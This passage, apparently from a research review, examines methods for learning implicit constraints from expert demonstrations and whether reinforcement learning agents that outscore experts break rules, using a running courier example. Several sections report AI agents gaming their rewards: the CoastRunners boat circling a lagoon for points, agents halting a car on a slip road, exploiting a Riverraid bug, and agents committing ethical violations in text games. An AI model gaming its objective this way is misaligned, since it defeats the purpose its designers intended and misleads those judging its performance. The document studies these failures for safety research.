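A weakness of the loop is that Anwar and colleagues use all of the policy's runs, whether or not they beat the expert. A half-trained policy may reach places that the expert avoids only because there is no point in going there, and the third step will push ζ down in those places too. Peng and Billard therefore add a filter, which uses a run to update the constraint only if it earns more than the demonstration that began from the same state.

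Even a run that passes the filter may contain many harmless steps. Peng and Billard therefore borrow from positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of machine learning for data in which some examples are labelled "yes" and the rest are unlabelled. The expert's states are the "yes" examples, since they are certainly feasible. The states in better runs are unlabelled, and the program must identify which of them are infeasible.

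Their first solution trains an ordinary classifier to tell the expert's states from the policy's. Suppose 40% of the feasible states in the combined data come from the expert. The classifier's output should then be about 0.4 for a feasible state, the chance that it came from the expert, and close to 0 for an infeasible one. The program therefore sets the dividing line halfway between them, at 0.2, instead of the usual 0.5. This only works if the expert and the policy visit the feasible states in the same proportions. If the policy has found a permitted road that the expert never uses, the classifier's output there will be near 0 and the program will mark the road as forbidden.

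The same two researchers drop this assumption in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* because they consider it unrealistic for many tasks. Their second method, PUCL, measures how far each unlabelled state is from the nearest states in the demonstrations. If the distance exceeds a threshold, PUCL treats the state as reliably infeasible. It then trains a classifier on the reliably infeasible states and the expert's states. States closer than the threshold mostly stay out of the training, so PUCL does not have to label them as feasible or infeasible.

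Both methods also store the infeasible states they have found. Once a policy learns to avoid a forbidden area, its runs no longer contain data from there, so without the stored states the network may drift back to treating the area as permitted.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to infer from 30 demonstrations that it should move more slowly than its motors allowed. Policies trained with PUCL broke the speed limits on 3.5% of steps on average, compared with 28.1% for the method of Anwar and colleagues. In another test, the arm had to reach past a set of tall cylinders. One version of PUCL found 94% of the forbidden space, but only 48% of the space it marked was really forbidden. The arm entered the forbidden space on only about 0.5% of steps. This is a good result for keeping a robot safe, but anyone who used the learned boundary to judge whether another agent had misbehaved would make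 many false accusations.

Someone must also estimate in advance how large the forbidden region is in order to set the threshold. At a threshold of zero, nearly every state that the expert didn't visit counts as infeasible. For one robot, the researchers chose the threshold by assuming that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were infeasible. The courier who didn't know about the 14 km road would be a difficult case at almost any threshold. An agent that takes that road passes the filter because the road is faster, and most of the road is far from anywhere the courier has driven. PUCL would therefore treat the road as reliably infeasible, even though taking it violates no constraint.

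### Learning without unsafe runs

The first two methods calculate their results from a known model of the environment, but the ones that train a neural network run a policy and observe the results. This is harmless in a simulator, but a company without a good simulator would have to let a real car or factory robot act unsafely. Offline methods avoid this by using only existing recordings. According to Zhang and colleagues, the main earlier method of this kind is ICSDICE, from 2024. It needs one set of recordings from experts and another from policies that may have broken the constraint. From these it constructs behaviour that would earn more than the expert's, which it uses to locate the unsafe regions.

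Counterfactual KKT (Zhang and colleagues) aims to remove this requirement. The program uses the demonstrations to learn a model that predicts the next state from the present state and action. It then uses the model to simulate small changes to the demonstrations and keeps the changed versions that would increase the reward. It treats these as examples of infeasible behaviour, although no vehicle has carried them out. The approach follows the 2018 method but replaces the known equations of motion with a learned model.

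The second half of the method uses the assumption that the expert is locally optimal more directly. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions put this assumption into equations. Without the terms for the vehicle's dynamics, they are

−∇r + λ∇c = 0,  λ ≥ 0,  c ≤ 0,  λc = 0

Here r is the reward, and ∇ now means the gradient with respect to the state and action. The constraint is satisfied when c is at most zero, and λ is the rate at which the expert's reward would rise if the constraint were loosened slightly. By the last equation, λ can be positive only where c is exactly zero, where any increase in c would violate the constraint.

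On the courier's 20 km road, a trip at v km/h takes 72,000/v seconds, so at 50 km/h, driving 1 km/h faster would save about 29 seconds. If c is the speed minus the unknown limit, the first equation makes λ about 29. Since λ is not zero, c must be zero, which means the limit is 50 km/h. This calculation requires no data on anyone driving faster. The same calculation would wrongly give a limit of 45 km/h for the courier who drives at that speed to save fuel.

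Counterfactual KKT trains a neural network to represent c, penalising it when the demonstrations fail these conditions and using the invented runs as examples of violations. If researchers already know the constraint's form, such as an unknown speed limit, they can solve for its value directly. Zhang and colleagues report that in simulated robot-control tasks their method recovers constraints better and leads to safer behaviour than existing offline methods, while using less data.

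A model trained only on safe driving is likely to be accurate only for similar driving, which is a good reason to keep the changes small. Even with small changes, the model could wrongly predict that the van can take a corner faster than its tyres allow. The faster run will then look like an improvement that the courier turned down, and the program may infer a hidden rule when the actual limit is friction.

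### Limiting the value of unfamiliar states

If the aim is only to train a safe agent, it may be unnecessary to recover the constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) take this approach with their SafeQIL algorithm in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. They argue against judging the safety of a whole run at once, as Anwar and colleagues do when they multiply ζ over all its steps. In a run of 100 steps, each with a ζ of 0.99, the product is only 0.37, so the run looks dangerous although every step looks almost certainly safe. The opposite error can also occur, when a run with a very high return seems attractive even though it includes a few steps whose safety is uncertain.

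SafeQIL works instead with the value of single actions, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking them. A separate network estimates how likely a state is to belong among the expert's. If a state probably doesn't, the program finds the most similar state in the demonstrations and uses the estimated value of the expert's action there as a ceiling for actions in the unfamiliar state. If the expert's action has an estimated value of 10 and a nearby shortcut has one of 14, training penalises the difference of 4 and pushes the shortcut's estimate down towards 10. A shortcut with an estimated value of 8 is already under the ceiling, so this penalty doesn't apply. In states outside the demonstrations, the agent also receives a safety penalty in place of the ordinary reward, which gives it a reason to return to familiar states if it has strayed.

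The ceiling applies the rule during training by making the agent treat as suspect any unfamiliar action that looks better than what the expert does. Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that the ceiling isn't absolute and that some unfamiliar actions will keep a higher value than some of the expert's. They claim advantages over existing methods on a range of benchmark tasks. But SafeQIL produces no map or speed limit that a person could inspect. Somebody who knew the area could look at the earlier methods' results and point out that the 14 km road is open to traffic, whereas with SafeQIL they would see only an agent that seldom takes that road.

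## Do reinforcement learning agents that outscore experts break constraints?

Constraint-learning algorithms assume that a return above the expert's is evidence of a violation. To test this assumption, researchers have to know the constraints and measure both the return and the violations. This is much easier in a simulator than on a real road, so most of the evidence comes from simulated robots and games, usually with an artificial agent as the expert.

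### Robots with a forbidden side

Liu and colleagues' 2022 benchmark for constraint-learning methods includes five simulated robots. Three of them, the Half-Cheetah, the Walker and the Ant, earn reward by covering distance but may not go more than three units behind the origin. The Swimmer may not go more than half a unit ahead of the origin. The fifth, a cart that balances a pole, earns up to ten times as much reward per step on the left of its track as on the right, but must not go too far left.

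The benchmark also includes highway driving, based on recordings of German traffic. The researchers cut the recordings into 3,041 short scenarios, and in each, an agent drives one car to its destination. In one version of the task, the agent must not exceed 40 m/s (144 km/h). In another, it must stay at least 20 m from other cars.

For each task, one agent learned from the reward alone using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Another learned using PPO-Lag, a variant that also receives the true constraint and adjusts the penalty for breaking it during training. The PPO agents tended to break the constraints and earn more reward than the PPO-Lag agents, whose compliance reduced their reward.

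The benchmark's experts are PPO-Lag agents, not people, and the standard dataset keeps only their runs without violations. The uninformed agents therefore outscored these experts largely by breaking constraints.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar pattern in another set of robot tasks, where plain PPO consistently had high rewards and high levels of constraint violation. The Half-Cheetah trained with PPO learned to run backwards, which is easy for that robot but against the rules of the task. Among the methods that accounted for the constraint, however, more violations didn't always bring more reward. On the Half-Cheetah, the paper's own method had no violations and the highest reward of these methods, while another had a very low reward and far more violations than the rest.

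### Limits chosen to matter

Liu and colleagues set the thresholds in the 2022 benchmark by experiment, to ensure that the constraints "matter". They blocked the direction in which each robot moves more easily, which is backwards for the Half-Cheetah, the Ant and the Walker, and forwards for the Swimmer. If they had blocked the opposite direction, a robot that didn't know about the constraint would probably have moved away from the barrier and earned a high return without violating the constraint.

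The experiment's design therefore partly creates the link between return and violation. The experiment shows that an agent will cross a limit when doing so earns more reward and nothing prohibits it, but not how often real limits reduce the reward available.

The highway limits also came from trial and error. The researchers first tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, which are closer to the law in most countries. But many of the recorded cars were already travelling faster when their scenario began, so the agent broke the limit before it had done anything. The researchers also tried minimum gaps of 40 and 60 m, but agents often drove off the road to maintain them. At the average speed of about 30 m/s, the usual advice to stay two seconds behind the next car means a gap of 60 m. The final gap of 20 m is two-thirds of a second at that speed, well short of the usual advice.

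In the cart task, breaking the constraint earns no extra reward per step. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 per step at a position of −0.01, and the forbidden region begins at −0.015, so a cart that balances in the narrow strip between them earns as much per step as one that goes farther left. An agent couldn't score much higher than a perfect expert, with or without a violation, but it could easily overshoot the strip by accident.

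Liu and colleagues say that the benchmark's expert demonstrations are not guaranteed to earn the highest possible reward, and that agents trained on inferred constraints can outperform PPO-Lag in some of the easier tasks. The benchmark scores these agents on the reward they collect without violations, so at least some of the excess return presumably did not come from breaking constraints.

### Violations that remain

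A policy trained under a constraint inferred from demonstrations should stop breaking the true constraint. Liu and colleagues tested this with four methods. GACL lowers the reward wherever the learned constraint marks an action as doubtful. BC2L trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's. MECL is the training loop of Anwar and colleagues. VICRL, Liu and colleagues' own method, estimates a range of possible constraints instead of a single one. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which each policy still broke the true constraint.

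| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cart and pole | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Highway, speed limit | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Highway, minimum gap | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

On the highway, even the most compliant method, GACL, broke the speed limit in about one run in seven. It also left the road much more often than the others, and its average return in the speed-limit task was −19.1, while the other three methods averaged between −1 and 1.

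A violation in this table doesn't prove that the program inferred the wrong constraint. Liu and colleagues warn that their training procedure can't guarantee compliance even when the learned constraint is correct. The returns they report alongside these rates also can't show whether violating the constraint increases the return, because they leave out the reward from runs with a violation.

The experts so far have kept to the rules. Liu and colleagues also tested experts that broke them, by making the experts take random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. As this percentage rose, the trained policies broke the constraint more often and earned less reward while obeying it. GACL and BC2L were affected most. MECL was the most robust, but its performance also fell sharply at 80%.

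Random actions are an easy test in one respect, because an expert gains nothing by acting at random, whereas a driver saves time by speeding.

### Speed pays and tilting doesn't

Liu and colleagues compared agents that knew a constraint with agents that didn't. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) instead follows agents through training to see whether their violations rise with their return. It tests the Ant, which gets a higher return by moving faster, against three hand-set limits modelled on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of safety tests. The Ant's speed must not exceed 6, its body must not tilt more than 45°, and its hip joints must not turn faster than 5.

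They then calculated the correlation between return and the share of steps that broke each limit. A correlation of +1 means the two rise together in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises. The table shows three of the seven agents.

| Training | Speed | Tilt | Hip speed | Any limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | +0.33 | −0.27 | +0.31 | −0.02 |
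| With a bonus for resembling the demonstrations | +0.70 | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| With the bonus withdrawn for breaking a limit or leaving the demonstrated range | +0.81 | +0.22 | +0.52 | +0.54 |

Across all seven agents, the correlation ranged from +0.33 to +0.81 for speed and from −0.27 to +0.22 for tilt. The difference makes sense because the Ant's reward depends on how fast it moves, so a speed limit restricts the behaviour that is rewarded. Tilting isn't rewarded in itself, and an Ant that leans too far may fall over.

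Even here, return would be a poor way to detect violations, because the violations most closely related to it were also the rarest. The agent trained on the task reward alone exceeded the speed limit in 0.1% of its steps, the tilt limit in 43% and the hip limit in 53%. Checking only the runs with the highest returns would be a reasonable way to find speeding, but it wouldn't be especially likely to reveal the tilting, which was far more common.

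The same agent broke at least one limit in about 80% of its steps, whether its return was below 1,000 or above 2,500. For the agent in the last row of the table, this figure rose from 19% at low returns to 64% at high ones. An Ant that hardly moves will rarely break a limit on speed or hip movement, so this agent's strong correlation may partly reflect whether the Ant had learned to run.

None of the three limits came from the expert. In the demonstrations that Malomgré and Simoens used for this analysis, 85.8% of the recorded states broke at least one limit. The limits therefore aren't implicit constraints in the expert's behaviour, and a return above this expert's would be no reason to suspect that an agent had broken them. The agent trained on the task reward alone scored well below the expert, with an average return of 2,807 against 4,443, so an observer who checked only agents that outscored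 the expert would not have examined it.

Malomgré and Simoens also tested a version of the task that rewards the Ant only for reaching checkpoints. They first gave the agent a bonus for resembling the demonstrations, then reduced that bonus in situations close to known violations. The average return rose from 2.89 to 5.22, and the share of steps with a violation fell from 88.4% to 80.2%. When they instead checked the rules at every step and removed the bonus after a breach, violations fell to 1.9%, but the Ant barely moved and its return was 0.20. A graduated penalty gave a return of 1.72 with 1.6% violations. Most of these runs stopped about halfway through the planned training, so the exact figures might have changed had they finished, but they show that return and compliance can improve together.

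Respecting some limits even helps with the task. In another of their simulations, eight walking robots shared a set of narrow corridors, and the researchers penalised them for coming too close to each other. A moderate penalty raised the success rate from 82% to 90%, plausibly because the robots learn more easily when they collide less often. A robot that ignored this limit would probably not outscore one that kept its distance here.

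### What violations buy

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, from 2023, measures ethical violations in 134 text-based games. The player chooses among written actions, and labels on the scenes record whether an action involves deception, theft, killing or some other violation. The games award points for achieving goals, so a researcher can compare a player's score with its conduct.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on ten of these games. An agent trained only to score points earned 29.67% of those available, compared with 11.98% for an agent that chose at random, and committed 62% more violations. This looks like good evidence that higher scores require worse behaviour.

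But they also trained an agent with an "artificial conscience", a language model that predicts which actions are harmful. During training, the program subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of those actions. This agent earned 27.65% of the points and committed only 6% more violations than the random agent. Compared with the purely score-driven agent, it earned about 7% less return and avoided about 91% of the violations beyond the random agent's level, so most of those violations had added little to the return.

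The number of points lost by avoiding violations also depended on whether the agent was constrained during training or only afterwards. Mujtaba and colleagues took the agent they had trained only for points and adjusted its choices after training, giving equal weight to its learned preferences and to a classifier that predicted violations. This brought violations down to the random agent's level, but it also cut the score to 15.6%. Unlike the adjusted agent, the agent with a conscience had been able to look for other ways to earn points while it was learning, which probably explains most of the difference.

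This experiment shows that an agent can more than double a random player's score with almost no extra violations, and that an agent trained only for points will commit many violations it hardly needs. The experiment had no human baseline, so it can't show whether an agent would have to behave badly to outscore a skilled human player.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) builds the same distinction into its tasks. It uses Craftax, a survival game in which cows and other harmless creatures are easy food. Killing them counts as a violation, but an agent can also plant and eat crops, so it can earn a high return without killing. In another task, an agent may harvest at most eight units of wood in each game. The researchers chose this limit because an unconstrained agent normally takes more, so obeying it lowers the agent's return.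 As in the 2022 benchmark, the limit is based on what an unconstrained agent does, so citing that agent's violations as evidence that high returns usually require them would be circular.

### The boat that never finished

A violation that nobody had planned would be more convincing. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-driven race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players without needing to finish the course.

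DeepMind (2020) attributes this behaviour to a badly built shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that helps an agent learn a difficult task. Such a reward can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. In a potential-based reward, the designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and a move from s to s′ earns

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

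Without discounting, a boat circling the lagoon would earn nothing, because it would lose on the way back everything it gained on the way out.

The excess return was a good warning in this case, even though one of the proof's premises was false. The human players were presumably trying to win the race, not to maximise the score, so they were not optimal experts for the reward the agent received. If somebody had told them that only the score counted, some might have found the lagoon too. The 20% excess reflected a gap between the score and the purpose of the game. It would have been harder to interpret if the agent had also finished the race, since a better driver could plausibly hit more targets on the way round. OpenAI doesn't describe the players, so the score alone doesn't show how hard they were to beat.

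Under Chou and colleagues' rule, the agent's circling would not have counted as a better run, because the boat never reached the required finish. If the designers had written down that the boat must finish, they would have caught the problem without comparing returns.

OpenAI called this behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also notes that agents that exploit flaws in their rewards have typically produced benign but unintended behaviour. Many such examples have been published, but we can't use them to estimate how often a return above the human level involves a violation, because people record strange behaviour, such as an agent setting its boat on fire, and would not have recorded an agent that simply raced well.

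### When agents become more capable

If finding loopholes takes skill, more capable agents should find more of them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this on four tasks: controlling traffic, setting rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards, each of which left out or misjudged part of the true objective. They then trained larger and larger neural networks on the faulty rewards and scored them on the true ones.

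The larger networks generally earned more of the faulty reward. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size. In one case, an agent controlled a car joining a highway. The true aim was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that the many cars already on the highway could continue at full speed.

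These experiments had no human expert to outscore. A standard model of human driving controlled the other cars, but it didn't provide a score for the agent's task. Pan and colleagues also measured the loss of true reward instead of counting violations, and whether there is a loss may depend on whose objective is treated as the true one. In the insulin task, larger networks gave safer treatment but used more insulin and cost more overall, even after counting the hospital visits they prevented. A patient who can't afford the insulin would object, but one with generous insurance probably wouldn't.

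In Riverraid, agents earned reward for keeping their plane alive while shooting as little as possible, but the true objective was the ordinary game score. Larger networks typically flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their true score rose too. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, and they also earned a high reward for survival. A high reward therefore did not show whether an agent was flying well or exploiting the bug.

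A reward that was harmless early in training could also become harmful later. With another Riverraid reward, which penalised jerky movement too lightly, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in newer systems, where high scores go with real quality early in training but stop doing so when optimisation pushes the system into unfamiliar conditions.

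The traffic task produced the most awkward result for anyone who monitors returns. Pan and colleagues gave agents finer control over their acceleration while keeping the network the same size. The faulty reward stayed roughly constant, but the true reward fell. The agents had used the extra precision to behave worse, and comparing returns would not have revealed this.

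## What if the expert was simply not optimal?

An agent can outscore an expert without breaking any rule if the expert did worse than the rules allow. A courier, for example, may not know the quickest road, brake clumsily, be tired by the afternoon, or drive more slowly than the rules require. This is the main objection to treating excess return as a sign of a violation, and researchers who infer constraints from demonstrations accept it. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) says it "can be unreasonable" to require nearly optimal demonstrations from people, who are not always experts at the task. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this inference for a globally optimal expert, but they don't expect the proof's conditions to hold exactly in practice, so they use it only as a rough guide to which runs are suspect.

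### Slow driver or slow road?

Suppose the only evidence is a set of recordings in which a courier drives 20 km at a steady 45 km/h and takes 26.7 minutes. Nobody knows the speed limit. The table lists some speed limits consistent with the recordings, the shortest lawful time under each, and the fraction by which the courier's time exceeds that shortest time.

| Speed limit (km/h) | Best lawful time (minutes) | Courier's excess |
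|---|---|---|
| 45 | 26.7 | 0 |
| 50 | 24.0 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 20.0 | 0.33 |
| 90 | 13.3 | 1.00 |

The first row describes a perfect driver under a strict rule, and the last describes a very slow driver under a loose one. An agent that takes 24 minutes has broken only the first row's rule. A thousand more recordings of the same courier on the same road wouldn't help us tell which row is right, because a driver with a steady habit behaves exactly like a driver with a strict limit.

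Occasional lapses are easier to handle than a habit or a gap in the courier's knowledge, because only the lapses make the recordings vary. Scobee and Sastry's method, for example, allows for an expert who sometimes picks the second-best route at random.

Excessive caution makes the distinction even less clear. If the courier never exceeds 45 km/h out of caution, that limit is an implicit constraint in the sense used here, because it appears in neither the reward nor the stated rules. Whether an agent should respect it depends on the courier's reason, but the recordings would look the same whether the courier was thinking of children who play near the road or just disliked how the van rattles at higher speeds.

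### A margin for imperfect experts

Chou and colleagues deal with this by stating in advance how imperfect the expert might be. They use costs, which an agent tries to keep low, such as minutes on the road. They call a demonstration ξ delta-suboptimal if it satisfies every constraint and costs at most 1 + δ times as much as the best feasible run, ξ*:

c(ξ*) ≤ c(ξ) ≤ (1 + δ) c(ξ*)

Here c is the cost of a whole run, not a count of constraint violations. Dividing the second inequality by 1 + δ shows that the best feasible run costs at least c(ξ)/(1 + δ). Any run below this bound costs less than every feasible run, so it must break a constraint. A run that costs more than the bound but less than the demonstration could either break a constraint or be better driving.

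For the courier who takes 24 minutes at the 50 km/h limit, a δ of 0.1 puts the threshold at 24/1.1, or 21.8 minutes. The agent that took 18 minutes is still below that threshold. An agent that takes 22 minutes on the same road is also speeding, but its time is above the threshold and so no longer proves it.

The 14 km road that the courier doesn't know about is a bigger problem. A lawful driver can cover it in 16.8 minutes, so the courier's true δ is 24/16.8 − 1, or 0.43. This lowers the threshold to 16.8 minutes, and no time above that proves a violation, including the speeding agent's 18 minutes. Someone who assumed a δ of 0.1 would wrongly accuse a lawful agent on the shorter road. They might be more confident than before, because they believed they had already allowed for the courier's mistakes.

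Chou and colleagues warn that little can be learned if δ is large. Even a small δ excludes some of the most informative runs, those that differ from the demonstration in a single place, because they usually save very little. With a δ of 0.1, a run has to save more than 9% of the demonstration's cost before it counts. A walker who cuts one corner of a lake probably saves less than that.

Somebody also has to choose δ. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard's filter treats a run as suspect only if its return, multiplied by 1 − δ, is at least as high as the demonstration's. They set δ according to how much the user trusts the expert. They used 0 in one robot-arm task and 0.03 in another, with demonstrations from a suboptimal artificial expert.

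This works when returns are positive, but in both of these tasks the reward was minus the distance travelled. Multiplying a run's return of −10 by 0.97 raises it to −9.7, so the run would count as suspiciously good compared with a demonstration that returned −9.8, even though it was slightly worse. Unless the code treats negative returns differently, the margin makes the filter flag more runs instead of fewer.

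### Human drivers in a simulator

A strict threshold ignores every run in the uncertain range, although a run just above the threshold is more suspicious than one that barely beats the expert. Chou and colleagues therefore also tried giving each run a probability of being unsafe. They tested this on people who steered a simulated car around an orange box and between trees. If a person's drive had cost c, the program treated any drive that cost less than 0.9c as certainly unsafe. For a drive with a cost c′ between 0.9c and c, the probability fell in a straight line from one to zero:

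P(unsafe) = 1 − (c′ − 0.9c) / 0.1c

Under the same rule, a run that took less than 21.6 minutes, compared with the courier's 24, would count as certainly unsafe, and a run of 22.8 minutes would have a 0.5 probability of being unsafe. The program also gives each square of the map a probability of being unsafe instead of a label of 0 or 1. The probabilities along a suspect run must add up to at least the run's own probability, so a run that is only slightly suspicious has little effect on the map.

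The resulting map had the largest error of all Chou and colleagues' experiments. They had expected this, since the program may have labelled some runs wrongly. The researchers assumed the 10% range for the drivers, which is equivalent to a δ of about 0.11. If a driver's cost had been 20% above the best possible, the program would have treated some safe drives as certainly unsafe.

### Constraints that don't exist

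If a program assumes that every demonstration is optimal, it can account for a poor one only by adding constraints. In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, the researchers expect their own method to do this, although they offer it as a hypothesis and don't test it. The way the method works makes it plausible. The program repeats two steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest return under the current constraint.
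2. Adjust the constraint so that the policies found so far cost more, while keeping the expert's own cost within the budget.

In an idealised version, the process provably ends with a policy that behaves exactly like the expert's, as long as no other policy earns the same return. Along the way, every policy that earns a higher return than the expert's becomes infeasible.

For the courier, the program might first find an agent that speeds along the 14 km road, and raise the cost of speeding there. It might then find an agent that drives the same road at the speed limit. This agent still beats the courier, so its cost has to rise too. The process can't stop until no agent beats the courier's 24 minutes. The learned constraint would then contain a real speed limit and a road closure that doesn't exist, with nothing to distinguish them.

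A result from Zhang and colleagues may be a small example of this. They gave their program one demonstration from each of several simulated robots. For the Half-Cheetah and the Ant, they specified that the constraint was a boundary behind the starting point, but not where it was. The true boundary was at −3 for both robots. The program estimated −2.98 for the Half-Cheetah but −2.05 for the Ant, which would forbid almost one unit of permitted floor. The Ant's demonstration also fitted the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for local optimality less well, which Zhang and colleagues consider consistent with the larger error.

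A poor fit to these conditions is a useful warning, because it means no position of the boundary makes the demonstration look locally optimal. The warning is less reliable when the program can choose a constraint of any shape, since it is more likely to find one that fits. The warning also wouldn't appear for the courier on the 20 km road, whose driving is locally optimal even though a better road exists.

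### Trying to beat the demonstrator

Other researchers start from the opposite assumption, that demonstrators could usually have done better, and try to train agents that surpass them. The best-known example is T-REX (Brown et al., 2019), which needs several demonstrations ranked from worst to best. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) explains that T-REX learns a reward function that gives higher totals to higher-ranked demonstrations, then trains an agent to maximise it. The learned reward can keep rising beyond the best demonstration, so the agent can improve on all of them.

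Rankings are hard to obtain, so the later methods D-REX and SSRR generate their own. They train a policy on the demonstrations, add increasing amounts of random noise to its actions, and assume that noisier runs are worse.

These methods don't need an optimal expert, but they can easily miss a constraint. Suppose a dispatcher ranks three runs on the 20 km road, which took 24, 27 and 30 minutes, from best to worst. The program could correctly learn that faster is better, and an agent that maximised this reward would drive as fast as the van allows. None of the runs exceeded the speed limit, so the ranking contains no evidence of it. The ranking would reveal the limit only if some runs had broken it and the dispatcher had ranked them lower for that reason.

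Burnwal and colleagues' own method, OSIL, uses evidence of this kind. They imagine a large collection of human driving in which every run has a high return but some runs break more rules than others. A second, smaller set contains runs that somebody has marked as undesirable, such as drivers going through red lights. The program learns a cost function C that should be higher for an undesirable run N than for a run U from the large collection. It uses this formula for the probability that N is the costlier of the two:

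P(N costs more than U) = e^C(N) / (e^C(N) + e^C(U))

The method then trains a policy to imitate the large collection while keeping the learned cost low. A high return doesn't suggest a violation here, because the undesirable runs and the good ones all have high returns. In simulated tests that included robots with speed limits, Burnwal and colleagues report policies safer than those of the best existing method by a factor of nearly 2.8. Recognising a violation of an implicit constraint may be easier than writing the constraint down, but people can mark only the violations they notice.

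### A shortcut can be progress or a violation

The two approaches conflict most clearly when something other than a lack of skill holds the expert back. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain et al., 2025) considers competent people who have to work with poor controls, such as a joystick that moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time. The operator knows where the arm should go but can't move it there directly.

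Their method rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal, whatever actions it uses. A state k steps from the end of a demonstration has value dᵏ, for some d below 1, and the reward for a move is the rise in value. If the agent takes an unfamiliar route between two states whose values the program can estimate reliably, the program fills in the values of the states in between.

For example, suppose d is 0.9. The agent leaves the expert's path eight steps from the goal, where the value is 0.43, and rejoins it three moves later at a state two steps from the goal, where the value is 0.81. The program gives the two unfamiliar states in between values of 0.53 and 0.66, as if they were six and four steps from the goal. The agent therefore earns a reward for every move of the shortcut.

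Peng and Billard's PUCL would treat the same shortcut differently. The shortcut beats the expert, so it would pass PUCL's filter, and if the two unfamiliar states were far enough from the demonstrations, PUCL would mark them as infeasible. The recordings would be identical, but the conclusions differ because one method assumes that the expert would have taken the shortcut if possible, and the other assumes that the expert avoided it for a reason.

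On a real robot arm, Li and colleagues' agent picked up an object and put it down in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a policy that copied the demonstrations. They call this ten times faster, although these figures give a factor of about eight. Here the assumption looks right, because the joystick had kept the operator from moving the arm along several axes at once.

Their simulated tests are harder to interpret. In a maze, they limited the expert's acceleration to a tenth of what the robot could do. The trained agent reached the goal every time, and all of its actions were outside the expert's range. Li and colleagues explain that these limits represent real demonstrations in which people restrict a robot's controls "for safety and reliability". If the higher acceleration was unsafe only while a person was operating the robot, the agent was right to exceed the limit. If it was unsafe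 for anyone standing nearby, the agent violated a safety limit with every action, and the test would still count this as a success.

One compromise lets the agent improve on the expert, but only within some distance of the demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (2019) shows that if every departure from an imperfect expert is penalised, the agent may never reach the best policy. It also proves that some finite tolerance is always wide enough to include the best policy. The width needed depends on how far the expert falls short, which is the same unknown as δ.

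### How far short do human experts fall?

Chou and colleagues' threshold requires an upper limit on δ, but observations of experts mostly provide lower limits. If one courier takes 27 minutes and another makes the same trip lawfully in 24, the slower courier's δ is at least 27/24 − 1, or 0.125. It could be much larger, because the faster courier may not be optimal either.

The known constraints give an upper limit on δ, but it is too loose to detect violations. Let c₀ be the lowest cost of any run that satisfies the known constraints, such as the van's top speed. The best feasible run can't cost less than c₀, so δ is at most c(ξ)/c₀ − 1. With this value, the threshold c(ξ)/(1 + δ) equals c₀. No run that satisfies the known constraints costs less than c₀, so no such run could prove a violation. A useful value of δ therefore has to come from evidence about the experts.

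**Differences between experts.** If ten couriers average between 24 and 27 minutes, the spread suggests roughly how much skill matters on this route. But it can't reveal a mistake they all make. They may all have learned the route from the same dispatcher, who had never heard of the 14 km road. And if the fastest courier is fast because of speeding, the comparison makes the others look less skilled than they are.

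Agreement between experts is better evidence of a shared rule when the experts differ in ways that ought to affect their driving. If ten drivers, both newcomers and veterans, in old vans and new ones, all drive at 50 km/h on an open road, they are more likely to be following a rule than to share the same shortcoming.

**Improvement with practice.** Suppose a courier's average time falls from 30 minutes in the first week to 25 after a month, then levels off at 24. If the later runs were lawful, the first week's δ must have been at least 0.25. The levelling off suggests that the courier can gain little more by driving the same road more skilfully, but a different road could still save several minutes. If the average is still falling, an agent that beats it may only be matching what the courier will achieve with more practice.

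**Performance when more is at stake.** Suppose a courier averages 26 minutes on the 20 km road, and a bonus for fast deliveries brings this down to 24. The two minutes saved might be time the courier had been losing through a lack of effort, but the bonus also gives the courier a reason to speed. The courier may have stopped taking a two-minute break on the way and still be driving at 50 km/h, in which case δ was at least 0.08. Or the courier may have kept the break and now be driving at 54.5 km/h, in which case we can't infer anything about δ from the improvement. To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to watch how the courier saves the time and know which limits to look for.

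## When has a superhuman return been harmless?

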